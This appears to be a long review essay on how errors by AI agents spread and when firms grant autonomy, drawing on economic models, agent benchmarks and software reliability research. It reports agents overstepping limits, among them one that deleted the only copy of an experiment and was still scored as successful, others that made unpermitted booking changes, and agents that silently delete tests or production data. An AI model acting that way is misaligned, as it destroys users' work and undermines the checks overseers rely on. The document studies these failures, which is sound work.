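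O*NET does not record the order in which people perform tasks, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in the most plausible order. They also used a catalogue of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC), where practitioners had written down the steps in order. The catalogue contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups.

| Prediction | O*NET occupations | APQC processes |
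|---|---|---|
| AI steps come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random arrangements | Average run of 1.16 steps, also longer than in random arrangements |
| People use AI more for a step next to another AI step | 4 to 6 percentage points more likely for each neighbour, with controls | Too few comparable steps to test |
| People use AI less where exposed steps are scattered | No detectable effect (−0.01 to −0.09 standard deviations) | −0.26 to −0.35 standard deviations |

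To test the effect of neighbours, the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations. Without fixed effects for occupation group or type of activity, AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did an adjacent one. Comparing within occupation groups or within detailed types of activity cut this difference roughly in half, and tasks two places away no longer mattered. The remaining difference of about five points is sizeable, since people use AI for only 13 percent of O*NET tasks. The evidence for an effect of scattering is weaker, because the effect appears only in the APQC data. Demirer and colleagues suggest that O*NET misses it because its task order is inferred. That is plausible, but the O*NET estimates are also consistent with no effect.

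The language model's ordering is the obvious weakness, and the researchers tested it thoroughly. Ten other prompts led to the same conclusions, and the method reproduced much of the known order in the APQC processes and in eight logs of real work. But even if the order is correct, the runs could have a simpler explanation, since neighbouring tasks are often alike. Someone who has used a chatbot to draft a letter will probably use it to edit the letter, whether or not this saves a check. Similar wording in neighbouring steps could also produce runs in the APQC data, because each step got its AI labels from the O*NET task with the closest wording.

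*Workflows and Automation* (Trammell, 2026) gives another economic reason for AI use to cluster. In its model, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little output, because workers still do some of the automated tasks by hand to stay good at the others. Automating the remaining tasks adds more. This would produce clusters of automated tasks even if checking cost nothing.

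More important for the prediction, the tests do not measure autonomy. Anthropic's data distinguish automating from augmenting uses, but without regard to a task's place in a sequence, so Demirer and colleagues had to merge the two. Their results show where people use AI, but not whether anyone checks the output between steps. Even if every run in the O*NET data were a real chain, the average run is so short that only about three in ten AI steps would go unchecked. The researchers call the results associations, which do not establish that chaining caused the pattern.

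### The case for verification cost

If checking is most of the human work, the effort it takes may predict autonomy better than the structure of errors does. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei makes a related argument about training: the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Sudoku solutions are quicker to check than to find, but testing a claim that a new diet is healthy takes years, far longer than making it.

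Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked as better or worse. A system trained by trial and error learns from the result of each check, so it learns more when checks are quick and accurate. People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing in advance, for example by writing tests for a program or an answer key for maths problems.

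Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and nearly all the popular ones meet his first four conditions. But he also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular if it didn't meet them, so his evidence includes few of the hard-to-check tasks needed for a comparison. His rule also concerns what AI can learn, not what people let it do unsupervised. Developers can train a model on maths problems with an answer key, but a customer who asks a new question has no key. The rule is therefore partly an explanation of capability, and an easy check during training makes autonomy likely only where the check, or the reliability it produced, carries over to real work.

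In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) analyze AI deployment by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of having people verify the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while verification is limited by human time and attention. Work that is cheap to automate falls in the "Safe Industrial Zone" if verification is affordable and in the "Runaway Risk Zone" if it is not. The other two zones contain work that is hard to automate, and are also divided by whether verification is affordable.

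They argue that AI first caught on in chat, images and short pieces of code because people can check these in seconds. These early successes fit the verification account, but they support the error-structure prediction equally well, because mistakes in a chat reply or a single picture also tend not to spread.

The two accounts differ more clearly about what happens where checking is expensive. Catalini and colleagues predict that many companies will stop checking AI's work rather than delay using AI. A company that deploys unverified agents gets the output immediately, while part of the harm falls on others or appears later, and competitors that do the same put pressure on the rest. Expensive verification would then lead to more autonomy. They expect the problem to grow as AI takes over routine work, because junior staff learn to judge such work by doing it. They also warn against having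 AI check AI, because the two may share blind spots. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how many companies have stopped checking.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Unchecked delegation can also spread within one company without pressure from competitors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. The employee weighs the chance of success against their own effort, but the employer usually gains more from success and loses more from failure than the employee does.

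In their example, the person succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the employee and 26 to the employer. Delegating without a check lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so the employee loses an average of 1.4 units and the employer 2.6. An employee who is poor at spotting the AI's mistakes, and so gains little from checking, will delegate whenever doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort. The employer counts only 30 percent of the effort saved, so if the task takes two units, the employee gains 0.6 units and the employer loses two. This happens even though the employee has made no error of judgment and does not trust the AI too much.

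Better AI can make this worse. If the AI's success rate rises to 70 percent, the employee's expected loss from delegating falls to 0.7 units. An employee who used to do the task by hand, with one unit of effort, will now delegate it. The employer loses 1.3 units in expected results and gains back 0.3 in saved effort. The loss disappears if the AI becomes as reliable as the employee. Employees who are good at finding mistakes may instead delegate the task and check the result, which can leave the employer better off than before. The best choice can switch abruptly between these options because the employee gains most by delegating either everything or nothing. Huang and colleagues show that a cost that rises with the amount of delegation would make the switch more gradual.

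They also show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases working alone and in 15 with AI help, which cut the time by about a third. The AI alone matched them in 14. A difference of two cases is far too small to confirm the model, and they present the exercise only as an illustration.

The model has only one task, so errors can't cascade in it, but it can still be used to work out when cascades should deter people from delegating without checks. If a mistake would spread and double the employer's loss from failure, from 12 to 24 units, the employee's decision wouldn't change, because none of the extra loss falls on the employee. If the employee's own loss doubled from six to 12 units, the amount of effort at which unchecked delegation becomes attractive would rise from 1.4 to two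 units. Cascading errors should therefore delay autonomy more when the person who delegates has to deal with the damage than when it falls on another department, a customer or next year's staff.

### Where the models disagree with the prediction

The table illustrates the differences with four kinds of work, on the assumption that AI can do each job reasonably well and that the jobs are otherwise comparable.

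| Job | Error structure alone | Chaining model | Verification cost, if people insist on checks | Verification cost, if competition wears checks away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning pictures (local errors, easy to check) | Early autonomy | AI does the work, but people check each caption | Early autonomy | Early autonomy |
| Translating labels into a language nobody at the company reads (local, hard to check) | Early autonomy | Stays with people | Late autonomy | Early autonomy without checks |
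| Changing a large program with good tests (cascading, easy to check) | Late autonomy | Early autonomy, with one check at the end | Early autonomy | Early autonomy |
| Long-range planning (cascading, hard to check) | Late autonomy | Stays with people | Late autonomy | Autonomy without checks once AI is cheap |

The accounts conflict most clearly over the well-tested program, where only the error-structure prediction has autonomy coming late. People use agents most in software, which counts against a prediction based on dependence alone, though capability and training data could also explain this. The translated labels would separate the remaining accounts. If companies commonly publish such translations unread, the reason could be that errors stay local or that competitors press them to, and a simple rule that AI goes first where checking takes little effort would be wrong.

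The models are still consistent with the prediction about compounding. In all of them, each unreliable step lowers a chain's chance of passing, and below some level of reliability the work goes back to a person. They differ in the consequences of a failed chain. If the mistake shows in the final output and the agent can try again, dependence between steps favors unsupervised work because one check covers the whole chain. If the mistake stays hidden, or the failed attempt has already done damage, such as sending out wrong bills, that dependence favors keeping a person involved at every step.

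## Experiments on how agents' mistakes spread

The economic models depend on assumptions about how often an agent repairs a mistake and how often a mistake goes unnoticed. Researchers can measure both rates by going through an agent's run step by step. In studies that do this, recovery means that the agent reaches the goal despite an earlier mistake, either because it repaired the mistake or because the mistake didn't matter.

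### Recovery from a first mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 agent runs on three sets of test tasks. In 1,851 of them, the agent worked in a computer terminal on jobs such as system administration and data science. In 565 it fixed reported bugs in real software projects, and in 102 it analysed biological data. The terminal and software agents used five models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2. Their runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. The biology runs averaged ten steps and used models as recent as GPT-5.5.

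A step counted as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Just reading a file, for example, didn't count. Two annotators independently looked for the earliest such step in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the first two annotators' agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was.

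The annotators found a first mistake in 1,122 runs, and the agent still solved the task in 30.5 percent of them. Another 588 runs failed without any single decisive mistake, usually because several weak decisions added up. These made up 43 percent of all failures, so only a little over half fit the picture of one wrong step ruining everything after it.

The recovery rate is also lower than r, the share of repaired mistakes in the probability models. The third condition would normally exclude a typing error that an agent corrects a moment later, so the 30.5 percent covers only serious mistakes. AI models have also improved since the study, whose agents failed in just over half of all runs. Claude Opus 4.6 solves about 82 percent of the tasks in a later version of the terminal test on a single attempt, though that score doesn't show whether the model recovers from mistakes more often or just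 makes fewer.

AI judges then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs by type. Errors of reasoning and planning made up 46 percent of first mistakes but 35 percent of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24 percent of first mistakes and 45 percent of all mistakes. An invalid command is therefore usually the result of an earlier mistake. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a program is installed may issue half a dozen commands that fail, and blocking those commands would not correct the false belief.

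### Feedback from the environment

Software agents recovered and solved the task after 72 percent of first mistakes, but terminal agents did so after only 19 percent. The overall recovery rate is close to the lower figure because about three quarters of the runs with a first mistake were terminal runs. With equal numbers of each, the rate would have been about 45 percent.

The software agents did better even though they were worse at noticing mistakes. In their written reasoning, they overlooked the first mistake in 76 percent of cases, while terminal agents usually noticed theirs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback agents get from their environment. In a software project, tests expose the fault and later confirm the repair, even if the agent never understood what it had done wrong. A terminal agent may know that something is wrong but have no way to tell whether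 its next attempt has fixed it.

Comparisons within each kind of work also support this. Agents that noticed their mistake recovered at a rate within two percentage points of those that didn't, and the software around the model made little difference. If r depends mainly on the task, a company can raise it by adding tests, without waiting for a better model. Software would then be cascading work in which many cascades get stopped, and the verification account depends on this to explain why AI gained autonomy early in software.

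The explanation is an interpretation, because the researchers never varied the feedback. Terminals also print error messages, and the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving agents the same programming job with and without the project's tests. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and the contrast between domains "directional".

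### Silent failures and the search for the mistake

Rahman and colleagues counted a failed run as silent if its last step was correct in itself. By this definition, 71 percent of failed software runs and 88 percent of failed terminal runs were silent, or about 84 percent overall. Most runs would end on a correct step anyway, because about 96 percent of all software steps and 89 percent of all terminal steps were correct. The measure shows that the last step reveals little about whether a run failed, but a user who ran a good test might still find the failure at once.

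A test of the result can also miss harm done along the way. In one terminal run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished its task, and the scoring program recorded a success. This was a local error by the definitions used earlier, since no later step failed, but nobody could undo it. An audit by an AI judge found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, three quarters of them irreversible. Between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two judges did the audit.

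To repair a failed run, someone has to find where it went wrong. The researchers gave six AI models the full record of each failed run and asked them to identify the first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software tasks, finding the exact step in 26.8 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 did best on terminal tasks, with 32.3 percent. Accepting answers within three steps of the mistake raised GPT-5.5's score to about half. On the short biology runs, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63 percent of the time. A small model trained for this job did better than the general-purpose ones.

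The models were better at telling whether a run had failed at all, but about two in five of the software runs that GPT-5.5 flagged were sound, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the real failures. Such errors make checkpoints less useful, because a company can go back to the last sound copy of the migration only if it can tell which copy that is. Otherwise it has to restart from the beginning, or from a copy that may already contain the mistake.

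### Whether mistakes cause more mistakes

Mistakes came in clusters. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time in software and 5.3 percent in terminal work. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4 and 58.1 percent, about 14 and 11 times as high. The p^n rule assumes these rates are equal. But the clusters were short. If each step's chance of being wrong depended only on the step before, a run of wrong steps would average 1.7 steps in software and 2.4 in terminal work. Agents then returned to steps that were correct in themselves but often built on work that earlier mistakes had damaged.

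Clustering doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next, because some runs are harder than others. Suppose agents get 2 percent of steps wrong in nine runs out of ten and 40 percent wrong in the tenth, and that no mistake affects later ones. Across all the runs, a step would still be wrong 28 percent of the time after a wrong step and 4 percent after a correct one.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the two explanations by planting mistakes. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the small models in the first experiment, was less than 50% likely to still be correct after 15 turns.

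The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled what share were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at that turn with an error-free history, but they too got worse as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute this to language models learning to continue a text in the most likely way, since another error is a likely continuation of a text full of errors.

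Qwen3 models that reason before they answer were unaffected by their earlier mistakes, even when every previous answer was wrong. Deleting the history helped the models that don't reason. Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in one turn. Without it, even the large models couldn't reliably add more than about six, whereas GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 added 432.

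Self-conditioning may not be needed to explain failures on long tasks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Although the models had explicit instructions for every move, their accuracy fell as the tasks got longer, following the curve that an accumulation of small random errors would produce. Mistakes can also spread through the files a model works on. Even a reasoning model that is unaffected by its earlier answers may have to work from a file that was corrupted at an earlier step. Sinha and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude this possibility, but in real work it is probably more important than self-conditioning.

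Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, looked for inherited errors in more realistic settings. They collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As they made the tasks longer, the success rate fell slowly at first and then collapsed. An AI judge sorted the failures into seven types, including the accumulation of earlier errors. In one example of this type, an agent forgets to exclude deleted records from an intermediate table, and every later total is too high. The judge agreed well with a human expert on 40 runs, but labels like these are judgments about what seems to have happened and can't establish the cause.

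Some of the collapse may not involve cascades. Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks either by inserting extra necessary steps, which they thought suited operating systems and databases, or by joining separate tasks into one, which they thought suited websites and robots. An agent given joined tasks passes only if it completes every one, so its success rate can fall even if no mistake affects a later task. Web success collapsed after very few additions, while operating-system and database work held up for longer. If dependence between steps were the main cause, operating-system and database work should have collapsed first, although the four kinds of work also differ in difficulty.

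### Consistency and severity

Two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, with five attempts at each. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Their measure of consistency is

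consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds on exactly four of its five attempts at every task has the same 80 percent success rate but scores only 0.36.

Over two years of releases, success rates rose much faster than consistency, and the newest models were not reliably more consistent than older ones. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt a task. Low consistency is a serious drawback for a company that wants to know in advance which jobs to hand over, but it also makes a second attempt from a checkpoint worthwhile.

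Rabanser and colleagues measured the severity of agents' mistakes but kept it out of their overall score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1 percent. In the airline tasks, an AI judge looked for violations such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check, and graded the severity of each as low, medium or high. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. A fair test of the prediction would need measurements like these so that it could compare jobs in which mistakes do similar harm.

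If agents were accurate enough, the way their mistakes spread might not matter. In *New Paper*, a summary of an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the accuracy needed for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9 to 99.999 percent, and doubted that agents built on language models were on course to reach it. They acknowledged that they might be wrong, partly because a straight-line projection of their own reliability scores would reach 100 percent in three years. They expected slower progress because they thought going from 99 to 99.9 percent was about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

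### Splitting a task and voting on each step

The studies above observe or plant mistakes in a task, while other experiments change how agents divide the task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move depends on all the earlier ones, and a model with a 1 percent error rate would normally fail within the first few hundred moves. Leading models working alone had reliably solved the puzzle only up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves.

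Their system, called MAKER, gives each move to a fresh agent that sees only the current position of the disks. Several agents propose the same move independently, and the system accepts a proposal once it is k votes ahead of every other. It also discards badly formed answers, because a model that gets the format wrong is more likely to have the move wrong too. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to one rival, the chance of accepting the right move is

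p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The table applies this to a model that is right 99 percent of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

With about four times as much computing, a task that would certainly fail becomes almost certain to succeed. MAKER completed the whole puzzle without a mistake, using relatively small models that don't reason before they answer. Better models need fewer votes, but the result didn't depend on having the best ones. The experiment shows that a long job can be reliable even when each step depends completely on earlier ones, provided the system corrects mistakes before later steps build on them.

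Voting works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any one wrong answer. If a model gets a particular step right 40 percent of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring a lead of four votes lowers its chance of getting the step right to about 16 percent. The method also requires a job already divided into small steps and answers that a program can compare. Unlike a move in the puzzle, a paragraph of a legal brief does not meet these conditions.

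Fresh agents also remove self-conditioning, since none of them sees the earlier answers. *LEAD* (2026) describes the same benefit in experiments on the Towers of Hanoi and a puzzle with jumping pieces. But isolation doesn't correct a wrong move that the system has already accepted. The next agent receives the wrong position and has no record that would reveal the mistake.

### Teams of agents

MAKER's agents all do the same tiny job. Companies more often give agents different parts of a task, in which case how mistakes spread depends on how the agents are arranged. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many of the others adopted it. When the agents worked in a chain, each passing its output to the next, the error advanced one agent at a time. Receiving the statement from several other agents made an agent more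 likely to accept it.

Other arrangements keep some failures local. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents post their findings to a shared store, and no agent waits for any other. The researchers ran it with up to 128 agents using the small model Qwen3.5-9B. When they added an agent that failed at every step, it posted nothing, so the others carried on. This is a mild test, since an agent that posts plausible falsehoods would be much more dangerous.

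Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all with the same computing budget. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In "centralised" teams, a coordinating agent handed out the work and reviewed the results. In the other two kinds, the agents discussed the task among themselves, with or without a coordinator.

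Independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures are estimates of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. Independent teams failed at tasks only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, with average success rates of 37.0 percent and 46.6 percent respectively. Once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification no longer predicted performance. Their data are therefore weak evidence that how a team is arranged matters because of how errors spread.

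Kim and colleagues' experiments are much better evidence that the structure of the task matters. On financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and regulation separately, centralised teams succeeded 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 34.9 percent for a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and independent teams succeeded only 17.0 percent of the time, compared with the single agent's 56.8 percent. The two sets of tasks had nearly identical complexity scores, so Kim and colleagues conclude that dependence between steps made the difference. However, the Minecraft teams seem to have done worse mostly because they spent their budget on messages. A single agent could craft an item in three turns, while a team assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check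 an inventory that every agent could already see.

Better models will probably reduce the value of teams of agents. Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, and by 2026 single agents were well past that level on many tests. Relying on a single agent also removes one way to stop mistakes from spreading, since no other agent reviews its work.

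### Damage to documents in 52 fields

Most of the evidence so far comes from programming or puzzles, but *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) covered 52 kinds of professional document, from accounts and recipes to sheet music and crystal structures. A model had to make a change and then reverse it, for example by splitting a ledger into one file per type of expense and then merging the files. A perfect model would restore the original exactly, so a program could measure the damage without an answer key. The model made 20 such edits in a row, each in a new session, so mistakes could carry over only through the document.

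After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 81 percent of the content on average, Claude Opus 4.6 73 percent and GPT-5.4 72 percent. The average over all 19 models was about half. About 80 percent of the total loss came from sudden drops of at least ten points in a single round trip. Better models had fewer of these drops rather than fewer small errors. Weak models mainly deleted content, while the best ones mainly altered it, which a reader is less likely to notice.

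Laban and colleagues describe these errors as compounding, but the damage grew more slowly than the p^n rule would predict. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3 percent of the content over the first round trip. Ten trips at that rate would leave 56 percent, but the model kept 72 percent. After 50 trips it still had nearly 59 percent, while a constant rate would have left about 5 percent. Some documents may be easy enough to stay intact through any number of edits, which would produce this pattern in the same way as the mixture of easy and hard tasks in METR's data. The averages give no sign that documents lose content faster once they are damaged.

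Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models handling it without loss. Across all 52 fields, even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' standard of 98 percent in only 11. The models had no tools in the main experiment and couldn't run the code, so their success with Python must come from their own ability rather than from test feedback during the work. Laban and colleagues point to earlier findings that models do best in fields where developers can reward correct answers automatically in training. This supports the capability account and weakens the case that feedback alone explains why Rahman and colleagues' software agents recovered so often.

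Four of the models did slightly worse when given tools for reading files and running code, though the researchers used only a basic set-up. In a smaller test, nine image-editing models did far worse than the text models, and the best preserved about 30 percent of the original after 20 edits. Image work is therefore not automatically safe to hand over, since each edit to a picture builds on the previous ones.

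GPT-4o preserved 15 percent of the content, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released 16 months later, preserved 72 percent. Models released since then have probably reduced the loss further. It is harder to guess whether they have also closed the gap between Python and the other fields, because that depends on what their developers trained them to do.

### From benchmarks to workplaces

Benchmarks mostly cover work that is easy to check, as Wei noted, and even that work can be scored wrongly. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, and removing those tasks raised the agents' measured accuracy. Laban and colleagues avoided the need for an answer key by asking for changes and then their reversals, but few office workers ask for 20 changes and their reversals without looking at the document in between.

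The agents in these experiments also worked without human help. In a workplace, a colleague may stop a run that looks odd or correct a file before anyone uses it, so recovery from mistakes could be more common than in the tests. It could also be less common, since companies change their databases and software while an agent is using them. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe an open dispute over whether the growth in METR's time horizons carries over to messier work. They add that the software around a model often limits the length of its tasks more than the model does.

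Mistakes on a benchmark also do no real harm. If an agent deletes a test database, the researchers load a new copy, so even an accurate failure rate doesn't measure what a company would lose. Researchers give the agent full autonomy at the start of every run, so they can measure what it does with that autonomy but not whether a company would grant it. A company might make the same agent ask for approval at every step, or never give it the job.

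## What software reliability research shows about containing errors

Programs are full of dependencies, so a mistake in one place can cascade, yet people use agents more in software than in any other kind of work.

Research on software reliability suggests that how far a mistake spreads depends partly on the work and partly on the safeguards engineers have built around it. Software engineers started building these safeguards long before there were AI agents. The writer Gene Kim describes their progress in his foreword to *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a report by Google Cloud's DORA research group. Little more than a decade earlier, he writes, releasing new software often took hundreds of manual steps and caused so much disruption that companies dared to do it only once a year. He also describes how Amazon's move from a single large program to thousands of small services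 helped it release 136,000 changes a day in 2015.

Coding agents may have succeeded for reasons other than error containment. Haldar points out in *Coding Agents Are Outliers* that the people who build AI models are programmers, so they use their own coding agents and notice their weaknesses. Programmers have also published far more about their daily work than most professions, including how they test and release code, so models have learned the containment methods along with the code. Early autonomy in software is therefore weak evidence that containing errors allows autonomy to spread. Stronger evidence has to come from how well these methods contain mistakes, and whether they still work when AI writes the code.

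### From fault to failure

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish three things that people usually call a mistake. A fault is the cause, such as a line of code that confuses day and month. An error is the wrong state that the fault produces inside the system, such as a wrong date in memory. A failure occurs when the system delivers the wrong service, for example by billing a customer a month late. A fault can lie dormant for years if nothing runs the faulty line, and an error that the program corrects in time never becomes a failure. When a component fails, its failure acts as a fault in any component that relies on it, which is how failures cascade from one program to the next.

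The customer-record migration shows how many chances there are to stop an error from spreading. Swapping day and month turns 3 April into 4 March, which is a valid date, but it puts 13 April in a thirteenth month. Of the 365 dates in a year, 132 become another valid date, 12 stay the same and 221 become impossible. A database that rejects impossible dates would probably raise an alarm within the first few records. The wrong dates can spread through the remaining 60 steps only if the agent or the code around it makes a second mistake by ignoring the alarm.

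In at least one type of software, most of the worst outages come from mishandling an earlier error. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly selected failures that users had reported in five systems for storing or processing data on many machines. They found that in 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, those in which most or all users lost service or data, the software had incorrectly handled an error that was not fatal in itself. Some of the error-handling code was empty or contained only a programmer's note such as "TODO".

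Simple tests of the error-handling code would have prevented most of these catastrophic failures, even if the tester didn't understand the software's design. Although the systems usually run on very many machines, Yuan and colleagues could reproduce almost all the failures with three or fewer, provided that several inputs arrived in the right order. They also wrote a program that searches error-handling code for trivial bugs, and it found 143 new bugs and bad practices that developers then fixed or confirmed.

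The 92 percent is a share of catastrophes. The study didn't count the errors that software handled correctly, so the figure can't show how often error handling fails. It does suggest a risk with agents. An agent that gets rid of an error message by adding an empty handler will seem to have finished its task, but it will have removed the signal that could have stopped a later cascade.

### Outages that outlast their cause

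Correct error handling can also prolong an outage. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Charapko and colleagues, 2021) draws on a decade of experience with very large systems to describe outages that can happen without any bug, hardware failure or wrong setting. A shock, such as a sudden rise in traffic, slows the system down. After an ordinary overload, the system recovers when the shock passes, but in a metastable failure it stays slow, as *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) explains.

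Repeated requests can produce this effect. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and receives 80. Half its machines fail for a minute, a queue builds up, and requests soon start to time out. The programs that sent them then retry each request twice, which raises the load to 240 requests a second. When the machines come back, the service can answer 100 requests a second again, but it uses that capacity on old requests that have already timed out. Nearly all the new ones time out as well, so the repeats continue. The service recovers only when engineers turn off the repeats or reject most requests until the queue has cleared.

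Each program in this example behaves sensibly, and the repeats are meant to make the service more reliable. Bronson and colleagues found that the root cause of such outages is often a feature meant to improve efficiency or reliability. If a faulty change caused the original shock, reversing it doesn't end the outage. Agents could add to the problem, since they also tend to retry when something fails.

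Metastable failures have caused outages of minutes to hours at large internet companies. *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, looked for them in public incident reports from organisations of many sizes. Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such failures well. Engineers can protect a system against the feedback loops they know about, but *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* described systematic protection against unknown ones as an open problem.

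### Six methods of containment

Version control stores every version of a program's code and records who changed what. An agent normally works on a separate copy, called a branch, and its changes reach other people's work only when someone, or an automatic rule, merges them into the shared version. Until then its mistakes affect only the branch, and afterwards anyone can restore an earlier version. Version control thus reduces dependence before the merge and adds reversibility after it, but only for what it stores. If the program deleted customer records while running, restoring the code won't bring them back. A complete history also makes a leaked password harder to remove, because the password remains in the old versions and in every downloaded copy.

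Automated tests help detect errors by running the program on prepared inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. They usually run before every merge, so they act as checkpoints that take almost no human time. But a test finds only the kind of mistake its author thought of, and Yuan and colleagues' findings suggest that programmers often forget to test what happens after something has gone wrong. An agent that can edit the tests can also weaken them. Kim lists "silently deleted tests" among the problems he has seen with AI, along with deleted production data (a business's live data).

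Isolation limits what a running program or an agent can reach. An agent may work in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with a copy of the data, and each live service may have its own database and only the permissions it needs. The parts then depend less on each other, which reduces the blast radius, the engineers' term for how much of a system one failure can affect. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly in a live data migration and catastrophic in regulated finance. Isolation fails where the parts share something, such as a password or a network. An agent in a sandbox can still leak a secret if it can read the secret and send messages.

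In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users first and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from errors, and comparing the two groups helps detect them. Staging does little to contain errors in anything that all users share.

A rollback restores the previous version of the software on the live system, often within minutes if the company has prepared for it. This reverses the code change, but it doesn't recall emails the new version sent or repair data it wrote. Sometimes the old version can't read that data.

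Error budgets limit the total harm over a period. A team that promises to keep its service running 99.9 percent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once it has used up those minutes, it stops releasing new features and works on reliability. Suppose the team releases 80 changes a month, 5 percent of them fail, and each failure takes the service down for ten minutes. The four failures use 40 of the 43 minutes. If agents double the number of changes and nothing else improves, the budget runs out about halfway through the month, which limits how much the team gains from faster coding. Error budgets protect poorly against rare disasters, because a single irreversible deletion can do more harm than years of short outages.

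Reversibility has a special place in the work of Xu and colleagues, who designed a scheme for insuring agents. They score the risk of each action as

risk = irreversibility × (weighted sum of blast radius, uncertainty, position in the run and attribution)

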